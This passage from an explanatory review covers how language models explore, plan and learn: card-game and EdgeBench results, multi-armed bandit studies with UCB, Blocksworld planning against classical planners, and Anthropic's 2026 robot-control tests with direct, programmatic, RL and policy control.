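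Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, thought the test held the models back. It found that they left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. It proposed making the models reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the skill. That choice is sensible for predicting how a model will behave if nobody supervises its notes, but it makes $L$ a lower estimate of what the model could learn.

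The limit at which the harness condenses the conversation also affects the score. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the lower limit than with a much higher one, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. A difference of 13.3 points is nearly three of the 21 objectives, about what most frontier models gain from eight games of practice.

### The comparison with people, and a banned card

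Epoch AI recruited 15 people from its benchmark creators' personal and professional networks, and 13 of them stayed in the study. They used a text interface built on the same game engine, had the same information as the models, and were paid for up to 60 hours. They could earn a bonus for reaching ten objectives, which Epoch AI labelled "better than AI" at the time. The best of them reached all 21 objectives.

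GPT-6 Astra then overtook the median person on average and occasionally matched the best. Its first results relied heavily on one card that lets a player avoid much of the game's planning around fatigue and travel. The best human player had also exploited this card, but earlier models had used it without realising its full potential. In September, Epoch AI banned the card to measure broader learning rather than the discovery of a single trick.

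The ban makes sense for that purpose, but discovering what the card could do was an achievement, and it is what one would want from an agent in an unfamiliar task. Astra's published score comes from a run without the card, whereas the human players were free to use it, so the comparison, if anything, puts Astra at a disadvantage.

Comparing how fast people and models learn is harder. For people, Epoch AI measures learning as the final score minus the score in the first two playthroughs. Early games counted for the models in the short runs, but the people knew that theirs didn't, so they may have tried less hard at first. That would inflate their apparent learning, although Epoch AI didn't see anyone treat an early game as a throwaway.

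### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench*, published by ByteDance's Seed research group in July 2026, measures improvement within one long attempt. Its 134 tasks range from software and mathematical proofs to eight games, and its results cover about 38,000 hours of interaction. An agent works on a task for at least 12 hours. It can test its work locally and submit it to a hidden judge, which returns scores or other feedback. The agent therefore gets much more help than a player in EBR-bench, who isn't told which objectives count.

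Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time:

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $S_{\max}$ is the level at which the curve flattens, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which it reaches half that level, and $\beta$ sets how steep it is. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. GPT-5.5 ended with 48.4. On the games alone, the two models scored almost the same, at 39.3 and 39.1.

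ByteDance's explanation is that each solved part of a task helps to solve the others. If $x$ is the share of the attainable score already reached, progress is proportional both to $x$, which provides something to build on, and to the share that remains:

$$\frac{dx}{d\ln t}=\beta x(1-x).$$

Solving this equation gives the curve above, which fits the data with an $R^2$ of 0.998. This isn't strong support for the explanation, because the best score so far can never fall and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the jumps in each one. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for this one.

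A rising curve could also come from luck, since an agent with more attempts has more chances of a good one. *EdgeBench* tests this on 17 tasks by giving Opus 4.8 either one continuous 12-hour run or six two-hour runs, each starting from scratch. The continuous run reached 43.0, and the best of the six shorter runs averaged 36.1. Accumulated experience therefore added about seven points over repeated attempts.

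Some of this difference may come from saved files rather than learning in the usual sense. In the continuous run, an agent could finish a half-written program, while the separate runs had to start over every two hours. EBR-bench isolates learning better because every playthrough starts from the same position and only the notes carry over. But EdgeBench covers many more kinds of work, and in most jobs people do return to unfinished work the next day.

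Files alone didn't make up for a smaller context window. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored higher with a context of a million tokens than with 200,000, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after twelve.

*EdgeBench* also found that newer models learn faster. On 18 tasks where all models started from similar scores, the gain over two hours grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The study reports that the tasks take an average of 57.2 hours of expert work each, but this figure doesn't show how a person's score would rise over the same 12 hours.

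### Descriptions, prior knowledge and advice

None of the prompted models trained on these games for the tests, but they had several kinds of help. In BALROG, software described the screen in sentences such as "a wall 5 steps ahead" and offered commands such as "far east", which moves a character a long way at once. For NetHack, it also supplied a map made of text characters. With this text, a model doesn't have to recognise walls or monsters in a picture, a task at which the 2024 results suggest models were seriously weak.

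BALROG's prompts also contained advice. The NetHack prompt included an instruction to look for the stairs down, a reminder that the model could descend only while standing on them, and a suggestion to write "Elbereth" on the floor, a word that frightens many monsters. Paglieri and colleagues correctly call this a zero-shot test, but several of the hints would not occur to a newcomer. The models did not always follow the advice, and died from overeating despite a warning against it in the prompt.

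Pretraining supplied far more knowledge of NetHack than any prompt did. Kenny describes Astra's run as "open book, including the source", so Astra could apparently consult the code that defines the game's rules. Ryan and colleagues call reading the source code practically a rite of passage among human players. The win is fair by those players' standards, but it is little evidence of how Astra would do in an equally complex game that nobody had written about.

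EBR-bench comes closer to that case. Its players get the rulebook, a card database and a map, and the models also have a tool for finding routes. The models' prompt includes an expert's result, 20 of the 21 objectives, so a model that is doing badly has evidence that a much better strategy exists. Epoch AI has also written a strategy guide with a recommended deck and explicit steps, which it calls an "answer sheet", but models get it only in separate experiments.

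## Problems with a known best method: slot machines and block stacking

Choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts and rearranging stacks of blocks are much smaller problems than NetHack, but they allow a stricter test because each has a standard algorithm with proven guarantees to compare a model against. In NetHack, nobody knows the best move at every point, so researchers can judge a model only by how far it gets. The slot machine problem requires a player to gather information before settling on a machine, and the block problem requires a player to plan a series of steps. Much of the case against language models as decision makers comes from these two problems.

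### Regret, and a rule that keeps it low

Gamblers call a slot machine a one-armed bandit, so researchers call the choice among several machines a multi-armed bandit. In each of $T$ rounds, the player picks an arm $a_t$ and receives a random reward. Each arm $a$ has a fixed average reward $\mu_a$ that the player doesn't know, and arms that the player leaves alone reveal nothing. The player therefore has to divide the rounds between exploring (trying arms to learn about them) and exploiting (choosing the arm that looks best so far). Regret is the expected loss compared with always choosing the best arm, whose average reward is $\mu^*$. In the notation of *DORA Explorer* (2026), it is

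$$R_T = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t}\right].$$

Suppose there are five buttons, one that pays out 60% of the time and four that pay out 40% of the time. Each press of a worse button adds 0.2 to the regret. Committing to a button too early can be worse than pressing at random. Over 100 rounds, random pressing loses 16 payouts on average, while settling on a worse button from the start loses 20.

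The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) guards against this with a bonus for arms that the player has seldom tried. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, write it as

$$A_t=\arg\max_a\left(Q_t(a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_t(a)}}\right),$$

where $Q_t(a)$ is the average reward from arm $a$ so far, $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the player has chosen it, and $C$ is a constant, for which they use 0.5. An arm with no tries has an unlimited bonus, so the rule tries everything once.

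After ten presses, say, the red button has paid out five times in eight presses and the blue button once in two. Their scores are

$$\text{red: } 0.625+0.5\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 10}{8}}\approx 0.89,\qquad \text{blue: } 0.5+0.5\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 10}{2}}\approx 1.04.$$

A greedy player, who always picks the button with the highest average, would press red, but UCB picks blue because two presses are weak evidence. If blue then gives no reward, its score falls to 0.78 and UCB returns to red, now at 0.90. But $\ln t$ keeps growing, so the bonus of a button that goes unpressed slowly rises until UCB picks it again.

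UCB's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds if $C$ is large enough. The greedy rule has no such guarantee, because a few unlucky presses can make it stop choosing the best arm permanently.

### Prompted models that stopped looking

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave the five-button problem above to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They varied five features of the prompt:

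- the story, which was about either buttons or online advertisements;
- a hint about the need to explore;
- the history, either as a raw list of presses and payouts or as a count and an average for each button;
- the answer, either one button or a probability for each;
- whether the model reasoned before answering.

In 5 of 10 runs of 100 rounds with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half. The greedy rule failed this way in 48% of runs, and UCB in 2%. In runs of 500 rounds, GPT-4 failed more than 60% of the time. More rounds don't help, because a player who has stopped pressing a button gets no new evidence that it gives good rewards. When GPT-4 had to give probabilities, it made the opposite mistake and spread its presses almost evenly until the end.

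Only GPT-4 with the hint, the summarised history and an extra reminder to reason avoided both faults. It failed in none of 10 runs and in about 1 of 40 longer ones. The same prompt with a raw history failed in about 5 of 40. These numbers are small, so the size of the summary's effect is uncertain, but it is plausible that the summary helps, because a model given a raw list has to do the counting itself.

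The summary is task-specific help, because whoever writes the harness has to know that only counts and averages matter in a bandit. If the payoff also depends on circumstances, such as which visitor sees an advertisement, each combination of circumstances and choice may come up only a few times. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that averages then summarise very little.

How bad the failure looks also depends on the length of the game. Over 100 rounds, the plainest prompt had a higher median reward than UCB, because the runs that found the best button early stayed with it instead of exploring further. By 500 rounds, it had fallen well behind UCB. Settling early is risky but can work in a short task, so the criticism that these models fail to explore applies mainly to long ones.

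### Working out the right choice and not making it

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, investigated why models stop exploring. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on bandits with ten arms. In 50 rounds, the model with 2 billion parameters tried four arms on average, and those with 9 and 27 billion tried six or seven. The models tried hardly any new arms after the tenth round. When they had to answer without reasoning first, each model tried only two or three arms.

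The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever arm appeared most often in its history, even if that arm gave low rewards. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this comes from pretraining. That seems likely, since a model trained to continue text would tend to continue a repeated pattern. The largest model mostly avoided this habit but was still greedy.

In NetHack, Paglieri and colleagues had noticed models taking actions that the same models could identify as fatal. A bandit problem lets researchers measure this gap between knowing and doing more exactly. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB algorithm, compute the score of every arm and then act. Its calculation identified the right arm in 87% of cases. When the calculation was right, the model chose that arm only 21% of the time. In 58% of these cases (64% according to the paper's introduction),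 it chose the best of the arms it had already tried, even though its calculation favoured a new one.

Reinforcement learning partly fixed this. Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller models on rewards from many bandits, using the models' own written reasoning. Regret fell for both, and the smallest model tried 12% more of the arms. It also copied less, though it still copied strongly when one arm had filled most of the history. The same method improved its tic-tac-toe play.

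The largest improvement came from a much simpler change, which was making the model try every arm once at the start. With that, the 27-billion-parameter model almost matched UCB. So it could choose well enough once it had seen a result from every arm, but it didn't explore enough on its own to get those results. With this rule, though, a person supplies the exploration, just as a person supplies the reward function when training a model on bandit rewards.

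Chen and colleagues found a further problem with training. They fine-tuned two small Qwen models on bandits, training some versions to imitate UCB and others with RL. The trained models roughly matched UCB's average regret, even in games six times longer than those in training, but they were more likely than the untrained models to abandon the best arm early and never return. Models rewarded for copying UCB even beat it on average, by dropping disappointing arms sooner. A company testing thousands of advertisements might accept a few severe failures in exchange for a better average, but a hospital choosing between treatments probably would not.

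Models still sometimes fail to act on what they know. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b in a maze with a key and a locked door. They estimated from the model's internal activity where it "believed" it was, and from its past choices how much it valued each position. They measured the gap as the value of the best move, given those beliefs, minus the value of the move the model made. Reasoning reduced the gap from 0.467 to 0.268. The estimated values are rough, since they predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Individual cases show the gap more clearly, including three in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

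### Bandits in 2026

Newer models mostly don't have GPT-4's difficulty with raw histories. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025, updated February 2026), Harris and Slivkins tested exploitation by itself. They gave each model a complete record of five arms and asked which arm had the best average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got this wrong and did worse as the record grew, while GPT-5-mini was right every time.

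Deciding what to try has improved less. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated the two skills with a game of four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red or green equally often. The player has 2 to 15 presses, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then has to name the odd one out. The presses earn nothing in themselves. If $P_{\text{best}}$ is the success rate of a perfect player and $P_{\text{ideal}}$ the rate that perfect reasoning would achieve from the presses the model actually made, its shortfall splits into

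$$P_{\text{best}}-P_{\text{model}}=\underbrace{(P_{\text{best}}-P_{\text{ideal}})}_{\text{poor choice of presses}}+\underbrace{(P_{\text{ideal}}-P_{\text{model}})}_{\text{poor conclusions}}.$$

A perfect player succeeds in 67.8% of games. People and the best model, GPT-5-mini, both succeeded in about 61%. Across eight models, longer reasoning reduced losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points but losses from poor presses by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model chose its presses worse than people did.

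Extended reasoning changed some models much more than these averages show. Without it, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence. Late in a long game, the button it pressed had, on average, about a 25% chance of being the odd one out, given what it had seen so far. With extended reasoning, that average rose to 61%.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (July 2026) reports a similar result. GPT-5 and two other models repeatedly chose which of two options to delegate to. In most runs they picked the same option nearly every time, whereas UCB usually divided its choices sensibly between the two. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models.

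Models can also rely on an arm's name instead of evidence. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave the arms names that suggested either the best arm or a wrong one. The table shows regret by the ninth turn with three arms, on a scale where 0 means no loss. The ranges cover an abstract bandit, a farming story and a clothing story.

| Model | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–0.90 |
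| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.00–0.04 | 0.79–1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13–0.15 | 0.17–0.27 |

In the clothing story with misleading names, OLMo tried one arm and stayed with it to the end. Gemini usually tried all three, which hurt its results slightly when the names were accurate and helped them a lot when the names were misleading. Knowledge from text is still valuable for deciding where to look first. When Harris and Slivkins asked models to pick a few promising candidates from a huge set, such as films to recommend or titles for a scientific abstract, the suggestions were much better than those of simple baselines. But the models in the table often failed to detect when such knowledge had misled them.

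The most recent of these tests looks more like laboratory work. In *Explore or Confirm?* (October 2026), Karim and Keon gave five models 60 noisy measurements to find a good protein variant among 160,000. At each step, a model could test a new variant or measure an old one again to check the result. The models had no tools, and reasoning was off or minimal. No method is known to be optimal here, so Karim and Keon compared the models with simple scripts. One script tries small changes to its best variant so far. After seeing the results, they chose how often this script repeats measurements, which gave it an advantage that the models didn't have.

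On an artificial set of variants, every model's final choice was worse than the script's. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94% of their budget on repeats, compared with 24% for the script. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% and often chose a winner based on one lucky reading. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest of the five, used 44%, which was closer to a sensible balance. On real data for a protein called GB1, GPT-6.1 Sol's final choice scored 6.36 and the script's scored 6.09, a difference within the uncertainty.

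A running summary of the measurements, which had worked for GPT-4 in 2024, changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points here. A list of untried variants helped much more, and on GB1 it closed most of the gap between the script and two of the models. These models apparently kept repeating measurements because they had run out of new ideas that the simulator would accept, rather than because they were greedy.

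The 2026 results support a narrower criticism than the one from 2024. Models with reasoning now interpret evidence well, but many are still bad at choosing what evidence to collect. None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026 with full reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in ARC-AGI-3 suggests that these models explore better, but those games are deterministic, unlike bandit problems.

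### Four blocks and eight steps

In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks between stacks on a table. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, gives the rules in plain English. The hand holds one block at a time and can take a block only if nothing is on top of it. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, take one off another block ("unstack") or place one on another block ("stack").

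*Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) has an example with four blocks. Block b3 sits on b1, which sits on b4, and b2 is alone on the table. The goal is to have b2 on b4 and b3 on b1. This plan works:

| Actions | Stacks afterwards, from bottom to top |
|---|---|
| (start) | b4, b1, b3 / b2 |
| Unstack b3 from b1, put it down | b4, b1 / b2 / b3 |
| Unstack b1 from b4, put it down | b4 / b1 / b2 / b3 |
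| Pick up b2, stack it on b4 | b4, b2 / b1 / b3 |
| Pick up b3, stack it on b1 | b4, b2 / b1, b3 |

Half of the goal is already met at the start, because b3 is on b1. The plan has to take b3 off b1 to free b4 and put it back later, so a player who never undoes a met part of the goal can't solve the problem. No shorter plan exists, since b3 has to move twice and b1 and b2 once each.

A classical planner, a program that searches for such plans, needs a formal description of the rules. In the usual formalism, a state $s$ is a set of facts, and each action has preconditions, facts that it adds and facts that it deletes:

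$$s'=(s\setminus \text{del}(a))\cup\text{add}(a)\quad\text{if}\quad \text{pre}(a)\subseteq s.$$

To unstack b3 from b1, for instance, b3 must be on b1, nothing can be on b3, and the hand must be empty. Afterwards, b3 is in the hand and b1 is clear. A planner doesn't use the meanings of the words, so replacing "unstack" with "feast" throughout doesn't change how it solves the problem.

Mystery Blocksworld replaces the names of the actions and facts with unrelated words. A harder version uses random strings. A person given the disguised rules could still work through the puzzle, though more slowly. If a model's success rate drops sharply, the model was probably relying on the familiar wording and on remembered examples of block stacking.

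### Kambhampati's argument

The early results were poor even when the problems weren't disguised. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam and colleagues tested the open model BLOOM and two versions of GPT-3, one of them trained to follow instructions. All three did badly, although no problem had more than five blocks and most had an optimal plan of eight steps or fewer. In a preliminary test, people found the shortest plan 70% of the time.

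Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues generalised from such results in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They argue that people mistake language models' knowledge about planning for the ability to plan. Models have picked up a lot of approximate knowledge, such as the usual steps for organising a trip. But producing a plan that works requires keeping track of how each step affects the next, and they argue that a model can't do this reliably by recalling similar text. They add that models can't reliably check their own plans either, so asking them to reflect doesn't solve the problem. This fits the results of Kim and colleagues, whose models usually lost accuracy when they revised answers without access to the correct ones.

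A language model can also plan in a loop with an external checker. The model proposes a plan, the checker tests it against a formal description of the domain, and the model tries again if the plan fails. Any plan that passes is correct if the description is accurate. If each proposal has an independent chance $p$ of being valid, the chance of finding a valid plan in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p=0.2$, ten attempts give a chance of about 89%. With $p$ close to zero, as it was for 2023 models on long or disguised problems, the checker would keep rejecting plans.

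The checker is a success signal in the sense used in earlier sections, and someone has to write the description it uses. This is usually less work than writing a reward function for each problem, because one description covers every arrangement of blocks. But a classical planner could use the same description to find the plan without a language model. Kambhampati and colleagues answer that their loop can handle problems that are too large for a traditional planner or too hard to express in its terms. That may justify using the loop on real problems, but the language model seems unnecessary for Blocksworld.

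### Reasoning models and the disguised puzzles

OpenAI's o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering, weakened the argument in September 2024 but didn't refute it. Ordinary language models had consistently done poorly on Mystery Blocksworld, the disguised version. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that o1 solved 247 of 600 of these problems, and 224 of 600 with random names and no example. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each, while o1 took one to two minutes.

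Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set a much harder test. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The prompt contained the formal rules, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked each finished plan without giving the model any feedback. The planners, among them two winners of the 2023 planning competition, had 30 minutes per problem. The table gives the number of problems solved, including results for Gemini 3.1 Pro that Corrêa and colleagues added in 2026:

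| Solver | All 360, normal names | All 360, random names | 45 Blocksworld, normal | 45 Blocksworld, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 | 26 | 26 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | 28 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
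| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lead of 11 problems out of 360 is small, and the gap varies a lot by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in one domain, where the planners solved 15 to 38. In Rovers, a domain about planetary exploration, it solved only 16, while the planners solved 28 to 34. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't plan.

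Gemini's success with random names does not seem to depend mainly on recognising familiar domains. Its reasoning showed that it often recognised Blocksworld and three other domains from their structure alone, so it may have recalled known strategies for them, but it never recognised the other four. If recognition explained most of its success, the random names should have hurt it far more in those four. Instead, the number of problems it solved fell by seven in each group, from 141 to 134 in the four it never recognised and from 104 to 97 in the others.

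The Blocksworld comparison also needs care, because the planners aren't the best possible method. You can always solve the problem by putting every block on the table and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up. Each block moves at most twice, with two actions per move, so $n$ blocks need at most $4n$ actions. A general planner doesn't have this procedure built in and can run out of time searching, whereas Gemini often used it. Gemini won partly because of prior knowledge about stacking blocks, which is a legitimate advantage for a system trained on text but doesn't make it better at search.

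Parts of Kambhampati's position still hold. A model's plan is still not guaranteed to be correct, so anyone who depends on it needs a checker. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan. The planners also need fewer computing resources. They ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

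The argument was also about models that recall text, whereas the later models have had another kind of training. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 probably comes from training on problems that require reasoning. As with desktop tasks, the results therefore can't show that text alone taught a model to plan.

### Letting the model write the algorithm

Most of these tests made the model carry out the algorithm itself, one choice or one step at a time. A model that can write and run code could instead write a program to do this. UCB takes about ten lines of Python, and the blocks-on-the-table procedure takes not many more. For 477 blocks, a program can print up to 1,908 correct actions almost instantly, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro had to produce its plans token by token and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

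Code would also close the gap that Schmied and colleagues measured. Their model usually computed the right arm and then chose another, but a program can compute the scores and always choose the arm with the highest one.

If critics claim that nobody can rely on a language model to run a bandit or stack blocks, a correct program written by the model refutes them. If they claim that the model can't explore or plan by itself, it is too strict to credit only the program when the model chose and wrote it without being told which one to use. The model supplies the policy here, whereas in Schuurmans's proofs of universality a person supplied the program and the model only executed it. Recognising that a task is a bandit is a large part of deciding well, and telling the model to use UCB would do most of that part for it.

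The experiments with code show how much depends on this recognition. Harris and Slivkins gave GPT-4 a Python interpreter for a problem in which each button's payoff depended roughly linearly on two numbers on a screen. GPT-4 then beat GPT-5.2, which had no interpreter, but the experiment cost about $70 and took over six hours, compared with a few dollars and under five minutes without code. In a second problem, the payoffs depended on descriptions of objects in a room, and the relationship wasn't linear. GPT-4o could run any method with the interpreter, but it didn't choose a suitable one and did worst of all the versions they tried. Linear regression got 70% right and beat every model, including GPT-5.2, even though it assumes a linear relationship.

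A model can write its own checker to replace the external one in Kambhampati's loop, but if it has misread a rule, it may repeat the mistake in the checker, which will then accept faulty plans. A checker built from someone else's description of the rules doesn't have this weakness.

In the protein search, even an expert programmer would have had to guess which method to write. Among the scripts without inside information, the one that fits a simple model to its readings did best on the artificial variants, but on GB1 it did worse than the script that tries small changes. On the artificial set, the small-changes script worked best when 24% of its measurements were repeats, compared with about 1% on GB1. The instructions didn't specify which kind of problem the models had.

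## Several robots and four ways of controlling them: Anthropic's 2026 tests

When a model stacks blocks, there is no time limit on each move, so having it write a program instead of choosing every move mostly saves effort and prevents mistakes. A robot may fall over before the model chooses its next move, so the method of control can determine whether the task is possible at all. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study that Anthropic published in July, tested twelve language models with several kinds of robot and several kinds of command. The simulated tests covered three toy control problems as well as a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The study also included some informal trials with a real four-legged robot.

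Claude Mythos Preview had the highest average, 0.389 on a normalised scale, and Claude Opus 4 the lowest, 0.115. These averages combine very different results, because the same model could do well or very badly with the same robot, depending on which commands it was allowed to give.

### Balancing a pole in four ways

Take a pole that stands on a hinge, with a motor at the hinge that can twist it to either side. If the pole is one metre long and has a one-kilogram weight at its tip, its lean $\theta$ from the vertical, in radians, changes according to

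$$\ddot\theta = 9.8\sin\theta + u,$$

where $u$ is the motor's torque. Gravity accelerates the fall more as the lean grows, so the motor has to push back early.

In *direct control*, the harness gives the model the pole's lean and speed, and the model replies with a torque. This repeats at every step, so the language model itself is the policy.

In *programmatic control*, the model writes a Python function that turns the readings into torques. A rule such as $u=-20\theta-5\dot\theta$ would work, because it pushes against the lean and slows the swing. For small leans, the coefficient of 20 is more than enough to overcome gravity's 9.8. The computer then runs the function at every step, and the model is needed again only to change the code.

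In *reinforcement learning supervision*, the model sets up a training run. It chooses a network and a training schedule, and it writes the reward function that a person would otherwise write, perhaps $\cos\theta$, which is highest when the pole is upright. The trained network then balances the pole.

In *policy control*, the language model gives instructions such as "stay upright" to a network already trained to balance the pole. The language model has almost nothing to decide with a pendulum, but it has more to decide with a walking robot, where it chooses where to go and the trained network moves the legs. This method still relies on task-specific training, which someone else did beforehand.

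### Why the simulator had to wait

If the motor does nothing, a pole leaning one degree will lean more than 11 degrees within a second. It would fall before a model that needs several seconds to reply could respond. For the legged robots, Berman and colleagues estimated that real-time direct control requires about 83 decisions a second. Models without extended reasoning made only 0.2 to 0.4, so they would have to be at least 200 times faster.

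The researchers therefore paused the simulation during each call to the model. At the speeds above, two simulated seconds of balancing would take about 166 calls and 7 to 14 minutes of waiting. They didn't pause it for the arm, which stands on a fixed base and doesn't fall over when it gets no command.

Pausing is a reasonable way to test whether a model knows which force to apply, and Berman and colleagues present the results as an upper bound. But no physical robot can have this help. Pausing affects the results for programs less, because a finished program runs fast enough without the model.

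Newer models haven't removed the limit on direct control. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that GPT-6 Astra took over a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second but lasted only five seconds because it was too slow. Another Huxiu article, *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (October 2026), reports that a single Astra reply took 18.56 seconds.

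Astra can get around the limit by writing programs. In a pilot test in *VICTR* (2026), it first wrote software that sends 30 position targets a second to a pair of robot arms, and then only had to plan the next one to three seconds of movement at a time. This works as long as the scene stays still. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a prototype benchmark in which the world keeps changing while the model thinks, so Astra's observations could be out of date before its action began. The drifting pop-up in OSWorld 2.0 caused the same problem on a screen.

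Low speeds also help. *These Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla* (Gault, September 2026) reports that Astra completed a course of cones in a parking lot, while Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol managed only a few metres. Astra succeeded after much troubleshooting, and a person kept a foot over the brake.

### A pinball game that no model had seen

Balancing a pendulum and controlling the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, are standard exercises with many solutions online. A model that does well on them may be recalling a controller instead of working one out.

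Berman and colleagues therefore invented a pinball game, TwinFlipper. The model controls a set of flippers and earns time while the ball is above a certain height and touching nothing. Scoring ends when the ball drops below the flippers. Careful, controlled bounces keep the ball in the air for much longer than the naive approach of hitting it as hard as possible.

Under direct control, every model did badly at TwinFlipper. When the models wrote programs, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did better than Opus 4 and 4.1. They had a similar lead on the pendulum, so their advantage is probably not just better recall of published solutions. Scores on single tasks were noisy, though, with only 35 attempts per model in most settings.

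Nearly all the models did worse when they trained a network than when they wrote a program. This isn't surprising, because a model had to get the reward, the network and the training schedule all right at once, and it had only an hour and a half for each toy problem. GPT-5.4 was the exception on TwinFlipper. It was weak with the other interfaces but was the only model that consistently trained a good player.

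### How much the models learned from failure

On the pendulum and TwinFlipper, all the Claude models did about equally well on their first attempts on average, with Opus 4 and 4.1 very slightly ahead. The newer models gained their lead on later attempts. Mythos Preview was an exception, since many of its first attempts at the pendulum worked, but the pendulum is also the task whose solutions are best known.

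Berman and colleagues conclude that newer models are better at learning from failed attempts. They may be right, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They compared each model's average first attempt with its average best attempt, and the best of several attempts will on average beat the first even if the model learns nothing. If every score were a random number between 0 and 100, the first attempt would average 50 and the best of five would average 83. A model whose attempts varied more would therefore look like a better learner. Epoch AI's card-game test avoids this problem by comparing the best of two games after practice with the best of two without it.

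One of the study's navigation tasks gives cleaner evidence. The model sees a map of an L-shaped hallway and must write out all the robot's movements in advance, without a camera. Practice runs on the same hallway improved results for all the models. Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run, while Opus improved more gradually. On a longer and harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded after 20 practice runs. The models had apparently learned a list of movements for one hallway rather than how to plan a route.

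Most of this learning also seems to be short-term. In tests with the robot arm, the researchers deleted everything from the model's context except the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, and some models improved. This is plausible for tasks where the current picture shows most of what matters. A long memory can matter much more in other tasks, as it did for models that had to discover the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game.

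### Four legs and two

The four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, has 12 joints, and the humanoid, a Unitree G1, has 29. The model has to coordinate all of a robot's joints while its weight shifts, and a small mistake can topple the robot unless the next command corrects it. The main tests were standing up from a collapsed position and staying balanced from an upright start.

Under direct control, where the model sets the motors itself, Opus 4.6 could keep the four-legged robot balanced but couldn't make it stand up. Having the models write programs to control the robot worked much better. Programs by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues considered long enough to show that it was stable. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote similarly good programs, although both were far behind under direct control.

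This success was fragile. The robot restarted from the same kind of position after every failed attempt to balance, and only a few models ever balanced it robustly on the first try. In tests where the researchers sometimes started the robot on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

No model ever got the humanoid to stand up, whether by direct control, through a program or through a network it had trained. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.7, the models did get better at keeping it balanced. Berman and colleagues concluded that current models can't control a humanoid without a pretrained policy.

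The Go2 has its own walking controller, so a program can use the robot without controlling every joint. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Opus 4.7 write software to operate a real Go2. Without human help, the model finished four tasks, such as connecting to the camera, in less than ten minutes. In 2025, two teams of Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, did the same tasks. One took 181 minutes with help from an older Claude model, and the other took 361 minutes without it.

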